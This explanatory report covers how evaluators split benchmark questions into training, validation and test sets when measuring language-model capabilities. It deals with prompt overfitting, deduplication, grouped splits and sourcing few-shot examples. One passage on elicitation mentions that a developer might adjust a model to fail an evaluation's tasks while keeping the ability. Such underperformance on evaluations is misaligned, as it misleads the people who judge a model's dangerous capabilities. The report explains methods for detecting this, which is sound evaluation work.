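# Train, validation and test splits when measuring what language models can do

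## What a capability score measures and what the three splits are for

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, are usually tested with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. An evaluator gives the model the questions and marks its answers automatically, producing a percentage score. Before reporting a score, evaluators usually rewrite the instructions, add solved examples, connect tools or train the model a little further. Dividing the questions into separate groups, called splits, keeps this preparation from distorting the score.

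Suppose a benchmark has 400 four-option questions, and a model answers 60% of unseen questions of this kind correctly once its prompt and settings are final. The evaluator assigns 20 questions to training, 280 to validation and 100 to testing. Someone who reads "60%" in the final report usually wants to know how likely the model is to answer a similar question outside the benchmark correctly. If the evaluator kept the splits separate, the answer is about 60%, with a calculable margin of error. If not, the score may be a poor forecast, even though every answer was graded correctly.

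### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that often share one name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those, most of which nobody has written.

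Most uses of a score need generalized accuracy. A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions needs to know how well it will answer those questions, which won't be the 400 in the benchmark. A government worried about chemical weapons also needs to know about more than 400 particular items. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a software update has changed the model's answers to a set of questions that engineers rerun every week.

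Estimates of the two kinds of accuracy also differ in uncertainty. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the accuracy it estimates. For generalized accuracy, NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, gives the simplest valid formula for the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. When each result is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. At p = 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.49, so the standard error is 2.4 percentage points on 400 questions and 4.9 on 100.

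A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh questions and computed the interval each time, roughly 95 intervals in 100 would contain the generalized accuracy. A score of 60% on all 400 questions gives an interval from 55.2% to 64.8%. The same score on only the 100 test questions gives an interval twice as wide, from 50.4% to 69.6%, so setting questions aside makes the estimate less precise.

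For benchmark accuracy this formula makes the interval too wide, because the questions are fixed and the only source of error is the model's inconsistency. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model's answer to the same question can be right on one run and wrong on another. Suppose the model is right nine times in ten on 250 of the questions and one time in ten on the other 150, which still averages 60%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 points, for its benchmark accuracy. For its generalized accuracy it is 2.4 points, because a different set of 400 questions might have included more hard ones. Asking every question ten times and averaging the results lowers the 2.4 points to 2.0, but only adding more questions can lower it below 1.9.

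This matters when two models are close. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on those questions, but that alone doesn't show it is better at the subject. Keller and colleagues also offer a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. In their evaluation of 22 models on three benchmarks, it produced narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

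These intervals account for chance in which questions were drawn and how the model answered them, but not for tuning. If an evaluator tuned the prompt on the same 400 questions, the formula would still give ±4.8 points for the final score, but the centre of the interval would probably be too high.

### Capability elicitation and its two errors

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training to measure them at a level relevant to the evaluation's objective. That level need not be the model's upper limit, but an evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use still has to find instructions that suit the model.

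*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists some of the elicitation techniques. An evaluator can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or place the model in a scaffold, which is code that runs it in a loop with tools and memory. According to the institute, research has found that such techniques can produce gains comparable to using five to twenty times more training compute. Because the effect can be that large, a score is hard to interpret without knowing what elicitation was used.

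Safety evaluators have further reasons to use active elicitation. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, notes that someone who steals a model could fine-tune it, and that users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts that evaluators didn't think of. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation with them when it published them, but this reasoning doesn't depend on the details of its procedure.

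Too little elicitation leads to an underestimate of what the model can do. If the first prompt for the 400 questions doesn't ask for a bare letter, and the marking software can't read one reply in six as a result, the score drops from 60% to 50% even though the model knows as much as before. METR's examples of this sort of failure include agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, and refusals on ethical grounds that a small amount of fine-tuning would remove.

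Overfitting, a gain on the questions used for tuning that does not carry over to new ones, produces the opposite error. Suppose the evaluator reads the 280 validation questions and finds seven on which the model considers two quantities and picks the smaller when the larger is correct. The evaluator adds a line to the prompt telling the model to prefer the larger quantity when in doubt, and the validation score rises from 168 correct answers (60%) to 175 (62.5%). If the larger quantity is right only half the time in the wider population of such questions, the pattern in those seven was a coincidence, and the model will still get about 60% of new questions right.

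More tuning corrects the underestimate but also creates more chances to overfit. During tuning, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a higher score comes from a repair or a coincidence. The evaluator can tell them apart by using questions that played no part in the tuning. The repaired answer format will help on those questions too, but the line about larger quantities won't.

### What each split may be used for

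Machine learning had this problem long before language models, and the remedy of splitting the data comes from that earlier work. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech whose first prototype appeared on CD-ROM in 1988, already had separate training and test portions. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data as the one simple trick that the whole field depends on. Benchmarks of this kind began as a way for funders to decide what to pay for, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how they became the dominant method for evaluating machine-learning models.

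The standard textbook arrangement divides the data into three parts. A textbook on Runestone Academy gives the example of a loan-approval system with records of 1,000 people. The developers fit the model to 600 of the records, use 100 to compare settings and choose between versions, and keep 300 for testing after development.

In a capability evaluation the same three jobs look like this:

- **Training split** (20 questions in the example). The evaluator may show the model these questions together with their answers, either as solved examples in the prompt or as fine-tuning data.
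- **Validation split** (280 questions). The evaluator may run any number of prompts, settings and techniques on these questions, read the replies and keep whatever works best. The answers stay out of the prompt. The winning score guides a choice and is not the result to report.
- **Test split** (100 questions). These questions play no part in any choice. The evaluator runs them after fixing everything else, and the score on them is the one that goes into the report.

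No question may appear in more than one split. In the loan example, fitting took most of the data, but the proportions are different here. A language model's developer has already set its weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) using an enormous body of text, so the evaluator may need only a handful of solved examples from the training split. Most of the work is comparison, so the validation split is the largest. The International Network likewise suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning as a starting point. "Training split" here refers only to part of the benchmark, not to the developer's text. If that text included test questions, the evaluator has a different problem, contamination, which can't be fixed by dividing the benchmark afterwards.

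### Fitting a prompt without changing any weights

The three splits still matter when an evaluator edits only the prompt, because the evaluator can overfit the prompt even though the model's weights don't change.

But the evaluator has still searched through possibilities and kept one because of how it scored on particular questions. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, put it in just these terms: designing a prompt is analogous to finding a set of weights, except that the search runs over texts instead of numbers. They then apply a standard result from learning theory. If someone picks from a list of K candidates that was complete before the scoring began, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate of every candidate exceeds its measured error rate by no more than

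√( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With the 280 validation questions and δ = 0.05, a single prompt's true score could be up to 7 points below its validation score. For the best of 50 prompts, the gap could be up to 11 points. The formula depends on the number of candidates and the number of questions, and it is the same whether the candidates are prompts or sets of weights. These are worst-case limits and the usual error is smaller, but an evaluator who writes each new prompt after studying the failures of the last is in effect choosing from many more than 50 candidates.

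In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt as the parameters and consider every possible hard prompt (one made of ordinary text) up to a given length. They prove that, small quantities aside, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt to guarantee that good performance on them carries over to new questions. If there are fewer questions, they can construct a model and a population of questions for which some prompt does almost perfectly on the sampled questions and fails on almost all the others.

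The formula offers little practical guidance. For prompts of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes about 477,000 questions to guarantee a gap of 10 points or less. With 280 questions, it guarantees nothing. The formula is more useful for relating the gap to prompt length, because a longer prompt has more room to store facts about the particular questions the evaluator tuned it on.

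In practice, prompts that people write by hand seem to overfit much less than these limits allow. Akinwande and colleagues studied this in classifiers that sort images according to written descriptions, and their explanation is that people choose from the small subset of texts that resemble normal language. By scoring each prompt by its probability under a language model, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 32% on the large image collection ImageNet, within 6 points of the measured error. This is reassuring for an evaluator who tries a few sensible wordings, but less so for one who uses software to search through thousands of odd ones or who has only 280 questions.

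There is also evidence that a model's score depends a good deal on the questions used to choose its prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) re-examined claims that models could learn a task from a few examples. Earlier researchers had often used many additional labelled examples to choose their prompts. Prompts chosen using only the few provided examples barely beat random ones and did far worse than prompts chosen on the larger sets. For one leading method of the time, choosing the settings under the same restriction cut performance by 2–10% across eight tasks. The earlier work had not counted most of the data behind its results. This was not overfitting, because the prompts chosen on the larger sets really were better.

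The same argument applies to sampling settings and scaffolds. An evaluator who tries five temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is) and keeps the best has fitted one number to the validation questions. Evaluators can fit a scaffold to those questions in far more ways. METR gives the example of a browsing tool that displays one web page badly. Extra code for that page may help with only one task, so METR counts the failure as underperformance by the agent, not as a bug. METR also treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks as a possible sign of overfitting. The International Network says that evaluators must tune prompts, inference settings and every other part of the protocol on data separate from the data they use for the final result, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

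### Other names for the same splits

Organisations use different and sometimes conflicting terms for the splits. NIST, for instance, calls the test data in its AITE programme "blind" and keeps it in a closed environment that developers can't access.

| Source | Training split | Validation split | Test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runestone Academy | training data | validation data | test data |
| METR | dev set | dev set | test set |
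| International Network | exploratory set (nearest match) | tuning set | evaluation set |
| *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* | provided examples | held-out examples | no separate name |
| NIST, for AITE | no separate name | no separate name | blind data |

METR's dev set serves as both a training and a validation split, since evaluators may fine-tune on it and use it to compare scaffolds. The International Network's exploratory set is only roughly comparable, because it holds two to five items for trying things out by hand and the guide does not describe it as a source of solved examples. In the 2021 paper, "held-out" refers to examples that researchers used to choose prompts, while many other authors call the test split the holdout. A score on "held-out questions" can therefore be a validation score or a test score, and the reader has to find out what the evaluator held the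 questions out from.

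## Dividing the questions

The evaluator should divide the benchmark before writing the first prompt, because a question is no use for testing once someone has tuned on it. The evaluator should first remove duplicates, then group related questions, assign whole groups to splits at random, record how and why, and finally restrict access to the test split.

### Duplicates and related questions

Benchmarks can contain the same question twice, especially when their builders merged older collections. If a quarter of the questions go to the test split, there is a 38% chance that one of two copies ends up in it and the other doesn't. The evaluator then tests on a question that has already guided the tuning. Keeping one copy and deleting the rest prevents this. If the copies have different answers marked as correct, at least one is wrong and needs correcting too.

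Word-for-word copies are easy to find, but paraphrases are harder to catch. *Grid-Mind* (2026) presents an AI agent that assesses requests to connect to a power grid. The paper reports results on 50 scenarios and uses 56 others to improve the agent's prompts. An automated check found no exact match between the 61 distinct user messages in the first set and the 72 in the second. That check would have missed a message about the same connection in slightly different words, and the 56 scenarios include deliberate variations in phrasing.

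Near-duplicates take more work to find. Software can replace names and numbers with placeholders, cut each question into overlapping runs of five words, and calculate the share of runs that two questions have in common. A benchmark of 400 questions has 79,800 possible pairs, but the evaluator only has to read the pairs with the highest overlap. This method catches a maths problem that reappears with new numbers. It will miss a completely reworded question, so the evaluator also needs a tool that compares meanings, or someone to read the questions carefully.

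Other questions are different enough to keep but still share a passage, a template or a source. A random split of individual questions fails here. Suppose the 400 questions cover 100 passages, with four questions on each. If the evaluator picks 100 questions at random for testing, each has a 98.5% chance of sharing its passage with a training or validation question. After tuning, the prompt may contain a solved example about that passage or a hint that applies only to it. If the tuned model answers 70% of questions correctly on passages that came up during tuning and 60% on new ones, the test score will be near 70%, even though no test question appeared in the tuning data.

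Shuffling the passages fixes the problem. Five passages go to training, 70 to validation and 25 to testing, which gives the same 20, 280 and 100 questions as before. Now every test passage is new, and the expected score is 60%.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives the same advice for a medical case, in which language models check AI-written clinical notes for omissions. Each test item is a pair of notes, and several pairs can come from one consultation. Those pairs share a transcript, an accurate version of the note and a list of facts, so splitting by pair would put all three on both sides. The researchers advise splitting "at the unit that shares structure", which here is the consultation. Software can enforce a rule like this. In *NLPG* (2026), which tests a way for AI agents to revise their own written policies, the researchers gave each benchmark a grouping key, a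 label for whatever its questions have in common. They checked for overlap by key as well as by question.

The right group depends on what will be new when people use the model. A company that wants a model to answer new questions about one staff handbook can put questions about that handbook in every split. If people will use the model on unfamiliar documents, the evaluator should split by document. If question A shares a passage with B, and B shares a template with C, all three belong in one group. In a benchmark built from a handful of templates, this may put most of the questions in a single group. The evaluator then has to decide which relation between questions matters most and report that choice.

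Grouping questions by passage also widens the margin of error. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it, so the evaluator learns less from four questions on one passage than from four on separate passages. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per passage and ρ is the correlation between results on two questions from the same passage. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the margin of error on 100 test questions grows from ±9.6 points to ±12.1. Shuffling question by question would have spread the test split over nearly 70 passages and reduced the margin of error, but the score would have been ten points too high.

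### Random assignment and the record

Benchmark files often come sorted by subject or difficulty. An evaluator who takes the top rows for validation and the bottom rows for testing may tune on biology and test on physics. Machine-learning researchers call this a train-test distribution shift. UK AISI includes handling it properly and avoiding data leakage among the core standards in its elicitation checklist. If the evaluator shuffles the groups before assigning them to splits, any remaining difference between the splits is due to chance.

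A computer's shuffle starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same shuffle. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares two programs that improve prompts automatically. The researchers shuffled each dataset with seed 42, then used the first 150 questions for training, the next 100 for validation and the ones after that for testing. They took 500 test questions from HotpotQA, where each answer draws on more than one paragraph, and 250 from the competition problems in MATH-500. Because the test questions come last, the researchers can add more from HotpotQA's 7,405 questions without changing the other splits, but they have already used all of MATH-500. The HotpotQA questions came from a file its publishers label "validation", so evaluators need to distinguish the publisher's labels from their own in their notes.

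The same seed may produce a different split if someone re-sorts the file or the software changes, so it is safer to also save the list of question identifiers in each split. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of language models that can stop computing early, used a salted hash to keep 8,517 test questions apart from its development data. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, and the salt is an extra string that the researchers add to the text first. When that number decides the split, each question's place no longer depends on the order of the file. An evaluator whose questions are grouped by passage can hash the passage's identifier, so that all its questions go into the same split. The study also recorded a fingerprint of its test list, which would change if anyone later changed the list.

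The evaluator has to choose the random seed for the split before seeing any scores. Trying ten seeds and keeping the split with the most favorable result is another way of tuning on the test questions.

Chance can still leave a small category nearly empty in one split. Stratification prevents this by shuffling and dividing each category separately. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia and Angola. It will divide 600 items into 420 for development and 180 for a blind set, stratified by language phenomenon, length and subject. The blind set gets 30% of the items, rather than the conventional 20%, so that it will hold about nine for each phenomenon. With only nine items, the margin of error at 60% accuracy is roughly ±32 points. The plan accepts this limit and uses scores for individual phenomena to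 help interpret the results, not as headline results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for explanations like theirs. It tells evaluators to make their own splits when a benchmark has none, and to document why they put each item where they did. Benchmarks often lack splits. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found no training split in several well-known benchmarks, including GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. For BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of many separate reasoning tasks, the researchers used 50 questions from each task for testing and the rest for training.

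### Locking the test split away

The simplest way to keep test questions out of tuning is to store them in a separate file that the tuning code can't open. The evaluator must also remove them from any pool from which software picks solved examples, which is easy to forget. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* removed all its test questions from that pool. It also used none of the 5,870 questions exposed in an earlier phase of the project to make later choices. It made no claims about two of its benchmarks because they had no fresh questions left.

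The International Network recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final test run. These labels let someone who checks the work later see when the test questions were used.

Test owners can go further and keep the questions private, as with the blind data in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Scale AI did this with DualChem, its set of 600 chemistry questions. Its head of policy told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the company held the data out so that models would never have seen it. Secrecy makes results harder for outsiders to check, but *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists test sets at risk of contamination among what evaluators may reasonably withhold. The Ongiini designers plan to publish both of their subsets and rely on developers' promises not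 to look at the blind one while building a system. Even if developers keep that promise, their web crawlers could still collect the file.

### How many questions each split needs

The International Network's July 2026 guide contains the most specific official advice on proportions. The Network advises evaluators to set aside two to five items as an exploratory set for manual experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no item in more than one set. In a footnote, the Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. An evaluator with a very large benchmark therefore doesn't need to tune on 70% of it.

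The Network refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for more detail on the three-way split, although UK AISI's public summary gives no proportions. The Network also based its guide on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which calls elicitation "performance optimization". NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version seems to have appeared by early October. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists performance optimization as one of the draft's four principles for designing an evaluation, along with comparability, external validity and cost control. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment discusses keeping tuning data separate from test data, so the Network's guide is more useful on that point.

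The running example uses 70% of the questions for validation and 25% for testing, which fits the Network's ranges. The evaluator can use a few of the 20 training questions for manual experiments.

Absolute size matters for the test split too. Doubling the split from 100 questions to 200 narrows the 95% confidence interval at 60% accuracy from about ±9.6 percentage points to ±6.8. In a benchmark of 400 questions, the extra 100 have to come from the validation split, which shrinks from 280 to 180.

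How much that hurts the tuning depends on what the evaluator needs to learn from the validation questions. Suppose only prompt A gets the right answer on 12% of questions, only prompt B does on 8%, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest, so A is truly four points better. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that A also scores higher on the validation split, with a coin toss to settle ties.

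| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test | Margin at 60% accuracy | Chance of picking prompt A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions | 20 | 280 | 100 | ±9.6 points | 93% |
| 400 questions | 20 | 180 | 200 | ±6.8 points | 89% |
| 200 questions | 10 | 140 | 50 | ±13.6 points | 86% |
| 200 questions | 10 | 90 | 100 | ±9.6 points | 80% |

If an evaluator has 400 questions and only a few prompts to compare, moving 100 of the questions to the test split looks worthwhile. A large validation split is easier to justify when there are dozens of candidate prompts whose scores differ by a point or two.

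Large faults show up in much smaller samples. If the marking software can't read one reply in six, an evaluator has a 97% chance of seeing the problem at least once with 20 questions, and a 60% chance with five. An exploratory set of that size is good for catching such faults, but it is too small to rank two prompts that both work.

Some evaluators rank prompts on very small samples. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for judging whether a source supports a claim. Two of the prompts each got 16 of the 24 development examples right, but on 120 held-out examples they differed by 8.34 percentage points, or ten questions. The better prompt solved every question that any of the alternatives solved, so all ten differences favored it, which would rarely happen by chance.

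A small sample can also show a gain that isn't real. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports improvements of five to seven points on 20 consultations but no such improvement on 47 others. One apparent gain of 5.2 points came from eight wins and three losses. If the two prompts were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 23% of the time.

Some benchmark designers have reversed the Network's proportions. *WirelessBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on problems about wireless networks, uses 25% of its questions for validation and 75% for testing. On a benchmark of 400 questions, that split would narrow the test margin to ±5.5 points. *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about drones, used 35 questions to choose each model's settings and 500 to test them. It presents the 35-question results as an analysis of the development set, not as an estimate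 for unseen questions. The intervals for those results cover only the variation between three runs on the same questions, which is the uncertainty that applies to benchmark accuracy. Both designs are reasonable when the choice is between a few very different settings, but a four-point difference between two prompts would be very hard to detect with 35 questions.

A benchmark of 200 questions is too small to give every split enough questions. If the evaluator keeps the same proportions, the test split has 50 questions, and a score of 60% has a margin of error that runs from 46% to 74%. That range is too wide to distinguish a mediocre model from a fairly good one. Doubling the test split brings the margin back to ±9.6 points but leaves only 90 questions for validation.

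### When there are too few questions

Nested cross-validation lets every question serve for both tuning and testing, though never in the same round. Suppose the evaluator has 200 questions and ten candidate prompts, where each candidate is a set of instructions plus a rule for picking solved examples. The procedure goes like this:

1. Divide the 200 questions into five parts of 40, called outer folds, and keep related questions in the same fold.
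2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other 160 questions into four inner folds of 40.
3. For each candidate, take the solved examples from three inner folds and score the prompt on the fourth. Rotate until each of the 160 questions has had a turn, then average the scores.
4. Choose the candidate with the best average. Rebuild its prompt with examples from all 160 questions, and run it once on the outer fold.
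5. Start again with the next outer fold, and forget everything from the round before.
6. After five rounds, add up the correct answers on the outer folds and divide by 200.

The usual formula gives a margin of ±6.8 points on 200 questions, half the ±13.6 for a 50-question test split. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the five rounds share most of their tuning questions, so their results aren't independent.

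The method also requires more model answers, 8,200 for the ten candidates compared with 1,450 for a single split with 140 validation and 50 test questions. If the candidates are fixed prompts with no solved examples, the evaluator can skip the inner folds, run each prompt once on all 200 questions and reuse the 2,000 answers in every round.

The five rounds may pick five different prompts, so the score should be reported as a measure of the procedure for choosing a prompt rather than of any single prompt. An evaluator who then uses all 200 questions to pick a final prompt has none left to test it on, and has to use the procedure's score as an estimate.

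A more serious limit is that nested cross-validation doesn't suit an evaluator who rewrites the prompt by hand after studying the model's mistakes. By the end of the first round, that person has read questions from four of the five outer folds, and will still remember them when those folds are used for testing. The method suits a fixed list of candidates, or software that starts afresh each round.

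Another option is to tune on a different benchmark that tests something similar and keep all 200 questions for the final test. The margin of error is also ±6.8 points, and tuning by hand is fine. However, the tuning may not transfer to the 200 questions.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) measured how well prompts optimised on one dataset work on another. The prompts were for extracting facts from text as triples, each made of two things and the relation between them. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses facts or invents them. Optimising a prompt on the SynthIE dataset raised F1 on SynthIE's test questions by 0.08, while optimising it on another dataset, REBEL, raised F1 on the same test by only 0.01. With a different style of prompt, optimising on REBEL lowered the score by 0.04. The researchers suspect that examples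 and summaries from the wrong dataset bias the prompt towards that dataset's patterns.

This result comes from one task and one pair of datasets, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a multiple-choice benchmark. The direction of the error matters more than its size. A prompt from another benchmark still gets a valid score on the 200 questions, but that score may understate what the model can do with better elicitation. An underestimate is probably acceptable to a customer comparing products, but it is a worse mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities, where it could make a model look safer than it is.

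Similar benchmarks may also overlap. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, so an evaluator who tunes on all of MATH and then tests on MATH-500 has tuned on the test problems. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* removed those 500 problems from MATH before using the rest for training.

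## Using the training split for few-shot examples and fine-tuning

Of the two uses for the 20 training questions, solved examples in the prompt leave the model's weights alone, while fine-tuning changes them.

### Building a few-shot prompt

A few-shot prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the question it must answer. Researchers call a prompt with five examples "five-shot" and one with none "zero-shot". The procedure is the same for any number of examples, k:

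1. Draw k questions from the training split, together with their answers.
2. Write them out in one layout, each ending with its correct answer.
3. Add one test question in the same layout, and stop where its answer would go.
4. Send the prompt to the model and compare the reply with the answer key.
5. Start a fresh prompt for the next test question.

Here is an invented two-shot prompt:

```
The following are multiple-choice questions about science.

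Question: Which of these melts at the lowest temperature?
A. Iron
B. Ice
C. Glass
D. Table salt
Answer: B

Question: What does a barometer measure?
A. Humidity
B. Wind speed
C. Air pressure
D. Rainfall
Answer: C

Question: Which gas do green plants take in to make sugar?
A. Carbon dioxide
B. Nitrogen
C. Helium
D. Oxygen
Answer:
```

The first two questions come from the training split and the third from the test split. A model that has learned the subject should continue with "A". The evaluator sends a separate prompt like this one for each of the 100 test questions, and the model retains nothing between prompts.

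Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, write the same thing as a formula. The model's answer is a random draw

y_test ~ P( · | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x_test ),

where each x is a question, each y is an answer, and everything to the right of the bar is in the prompt.

### How GPT-3 and MMLU supplied their examples

Few-shot prompts became a standard way to test language models after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew k examples at random from a task's training set for each question they scored. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. More examples usually helped, but not always. If a task had separate development and test sets, they tried a few values of k on the development set and used the best one on the test set.

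Some tasks had no training set. For LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and StoryCloze, where it picks the right ending for a story, the researchers took examples from the development set and evaluated the model on the test set, which kept the test answers out of the prompt. The original Winograd task, a test of commonsense reasoning, had only one set of questions, so they took examples from the same questions they evaluated the model on. For many tasks with private test sets, they reported development-set results, which this report calls validation scores.

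GPT-3 also did better on LAMBADA with several examples (86.4% right) than with none (76.2%), though it did worse with one (72.5%). Brown and colleagues point out that the passage alone doesn't indicate that the missing text must be exactly one word, but a language model can infer this from examples. The zero-shot prompt also had a different layout, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

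MMLU is a benchmark covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) set aside five questions per subject as fixed examples, 1,540 questions for choosing settings and 14,079 for testing. They called the set of examples a "dev set", but it serves as a training split. Their prompts named the subject, included up to five solved examples and ended with "Answer:". They took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with examples and about 37.7% without.

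Fixed few-shot examples make scores easier to compare because every team can use the same prompt. If each team drew its examples at random, each would run a slightly different test.

### What evaluation software does by default

Most evaluators now use software to assemble prompts. One such program, EleutherAI's open-source lm-evaluation-harness, runs benchmarks from short configuration files. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, prompts are zero-shot by default. An evaluator who wants examples can type in a fixed list or name a split, from which the program draws examples either at random or from the top of the file.

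If an evaluator asks for few-shot examples without saying where to take them from, the code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Class* logs a warning and uses the training split, or the validation split if the configuration file doesn't name a training split. If the file names neither, the code takes the examples from the test split and logs a second warning that this "is not recommended".

This order depends on which splits the task file lists, not on which ones the dataset has. *Your First Task*, a tutorial for lm-evaluation-harness, includes a sample file for GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, that lists only the test split. With the published code, running that file with eight few-shot examples puts eight test questions and their answers in the prompt, even though GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. The code logs a warning, but it is easy to miss in a long log.

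For the running example, these lines avoid the problem:

```
training_split: train
validation_split: validation
fewshot_split: train
num_fewshot: 5
```

The lines leave out the test split so that the evaluator can use this file for all the tuning. lm-evaluation-harness scores the model on the test split if the file specifies one and on the validation split otherwise. For the final run, the evaluator uses a second file that adds the test split.

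### Fixed or random examples, their order and their wording

There are 15,504 ways to choose five training examples from 20, and 120 ways to order each set, so there are almost 1.9 million possible prompts. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) found that GPT-3's results varied significantly with the examples in the prompt.

The evaluator can use one fixed set of few-shot examples for every question or draw a new set each time. Suppose accuracy averages 60% across different sets, with a standard deviation of three points, and the test has 100 questions. If the evaluator uses a fixed set, the score estimates the accuracy of a typical set with a margin of error of about ±11.3 points, because a bad set lowers accuracy across the whole test. Drawing a new set for each question reduces the margin to about ±9.6 points, because good and bad sets average out. A company that will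 use one particular prompt with its customers should test that prompt, and the extra error doesn't apply because the company isn't estimating how other sets would perform.

Randomly drawn examples can also favour one answer letter. With four equally likely letters, there is a 41% chance that at least three of five examples share the same correct letter, which might bias the model towards it. *TurkishMMLU* (2024), a benchmark of Turkish high-school questions, avoids this by using five examples per subject, each with a different correct letter.

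Even the wording of a prompt can affect scores unpredictably. Wang and colleagues found that deleting words from prompts until they read like gibberish often raised scores. When they cut one reasoning instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", an older OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%. They chose their prompts on a validation set and reported scores on a separate test set, as anyone who tries several sets or orders of examples should.

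### Examples retrieved by similarity

With a large training split, software can pick different examples for each test question. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then chose the training examples whose embeddings were closest to the test question's.

The best-known use of this method is Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers built to test GPT-4 on medical exams and described in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023). They first had GPT-4 write out its reasoning for every training question, and discarded any question it got wrong. For each test question, the software retrieved the five most similar training questions and put them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answered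 the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the researchers scored its most common answer.

On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a plain five-shot prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. Written reasoning contributed 3.4 points of the improvement, and the few-shot examples and reshuffled votes contributed 2.2 each. Nori and colleagues call these figures approximate because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

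The researchers were also unusually careful about overfitting for that time. They recognised that a prompt containing a "lookup table" of benchmark questions would do much better on those questions than on new ones, so they set aside a random 20% of each benchmark as "eyes-off" data, which they didn't look at until the prompt was final. Averaged over nine datasets, GPT-4 scored 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the eyes-off ones. The eyes-off score was higher for six of the nine datasets, but nine coin tosses would give six or more heads about a quarter of the time. We can reasonably conclude that the prompt had not overfitted noticeably, but not that it worked better on new questions.

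However, the comparison can't rule out every kind of leakage. Suppose some test questions had near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers chose the eyes-off questions at random, so the eyes-off questions would have about as many near-duplicates as the rest. Retrieving these near-duplicates would raise both scores by about the same amount, and the gap would stay close to zero.

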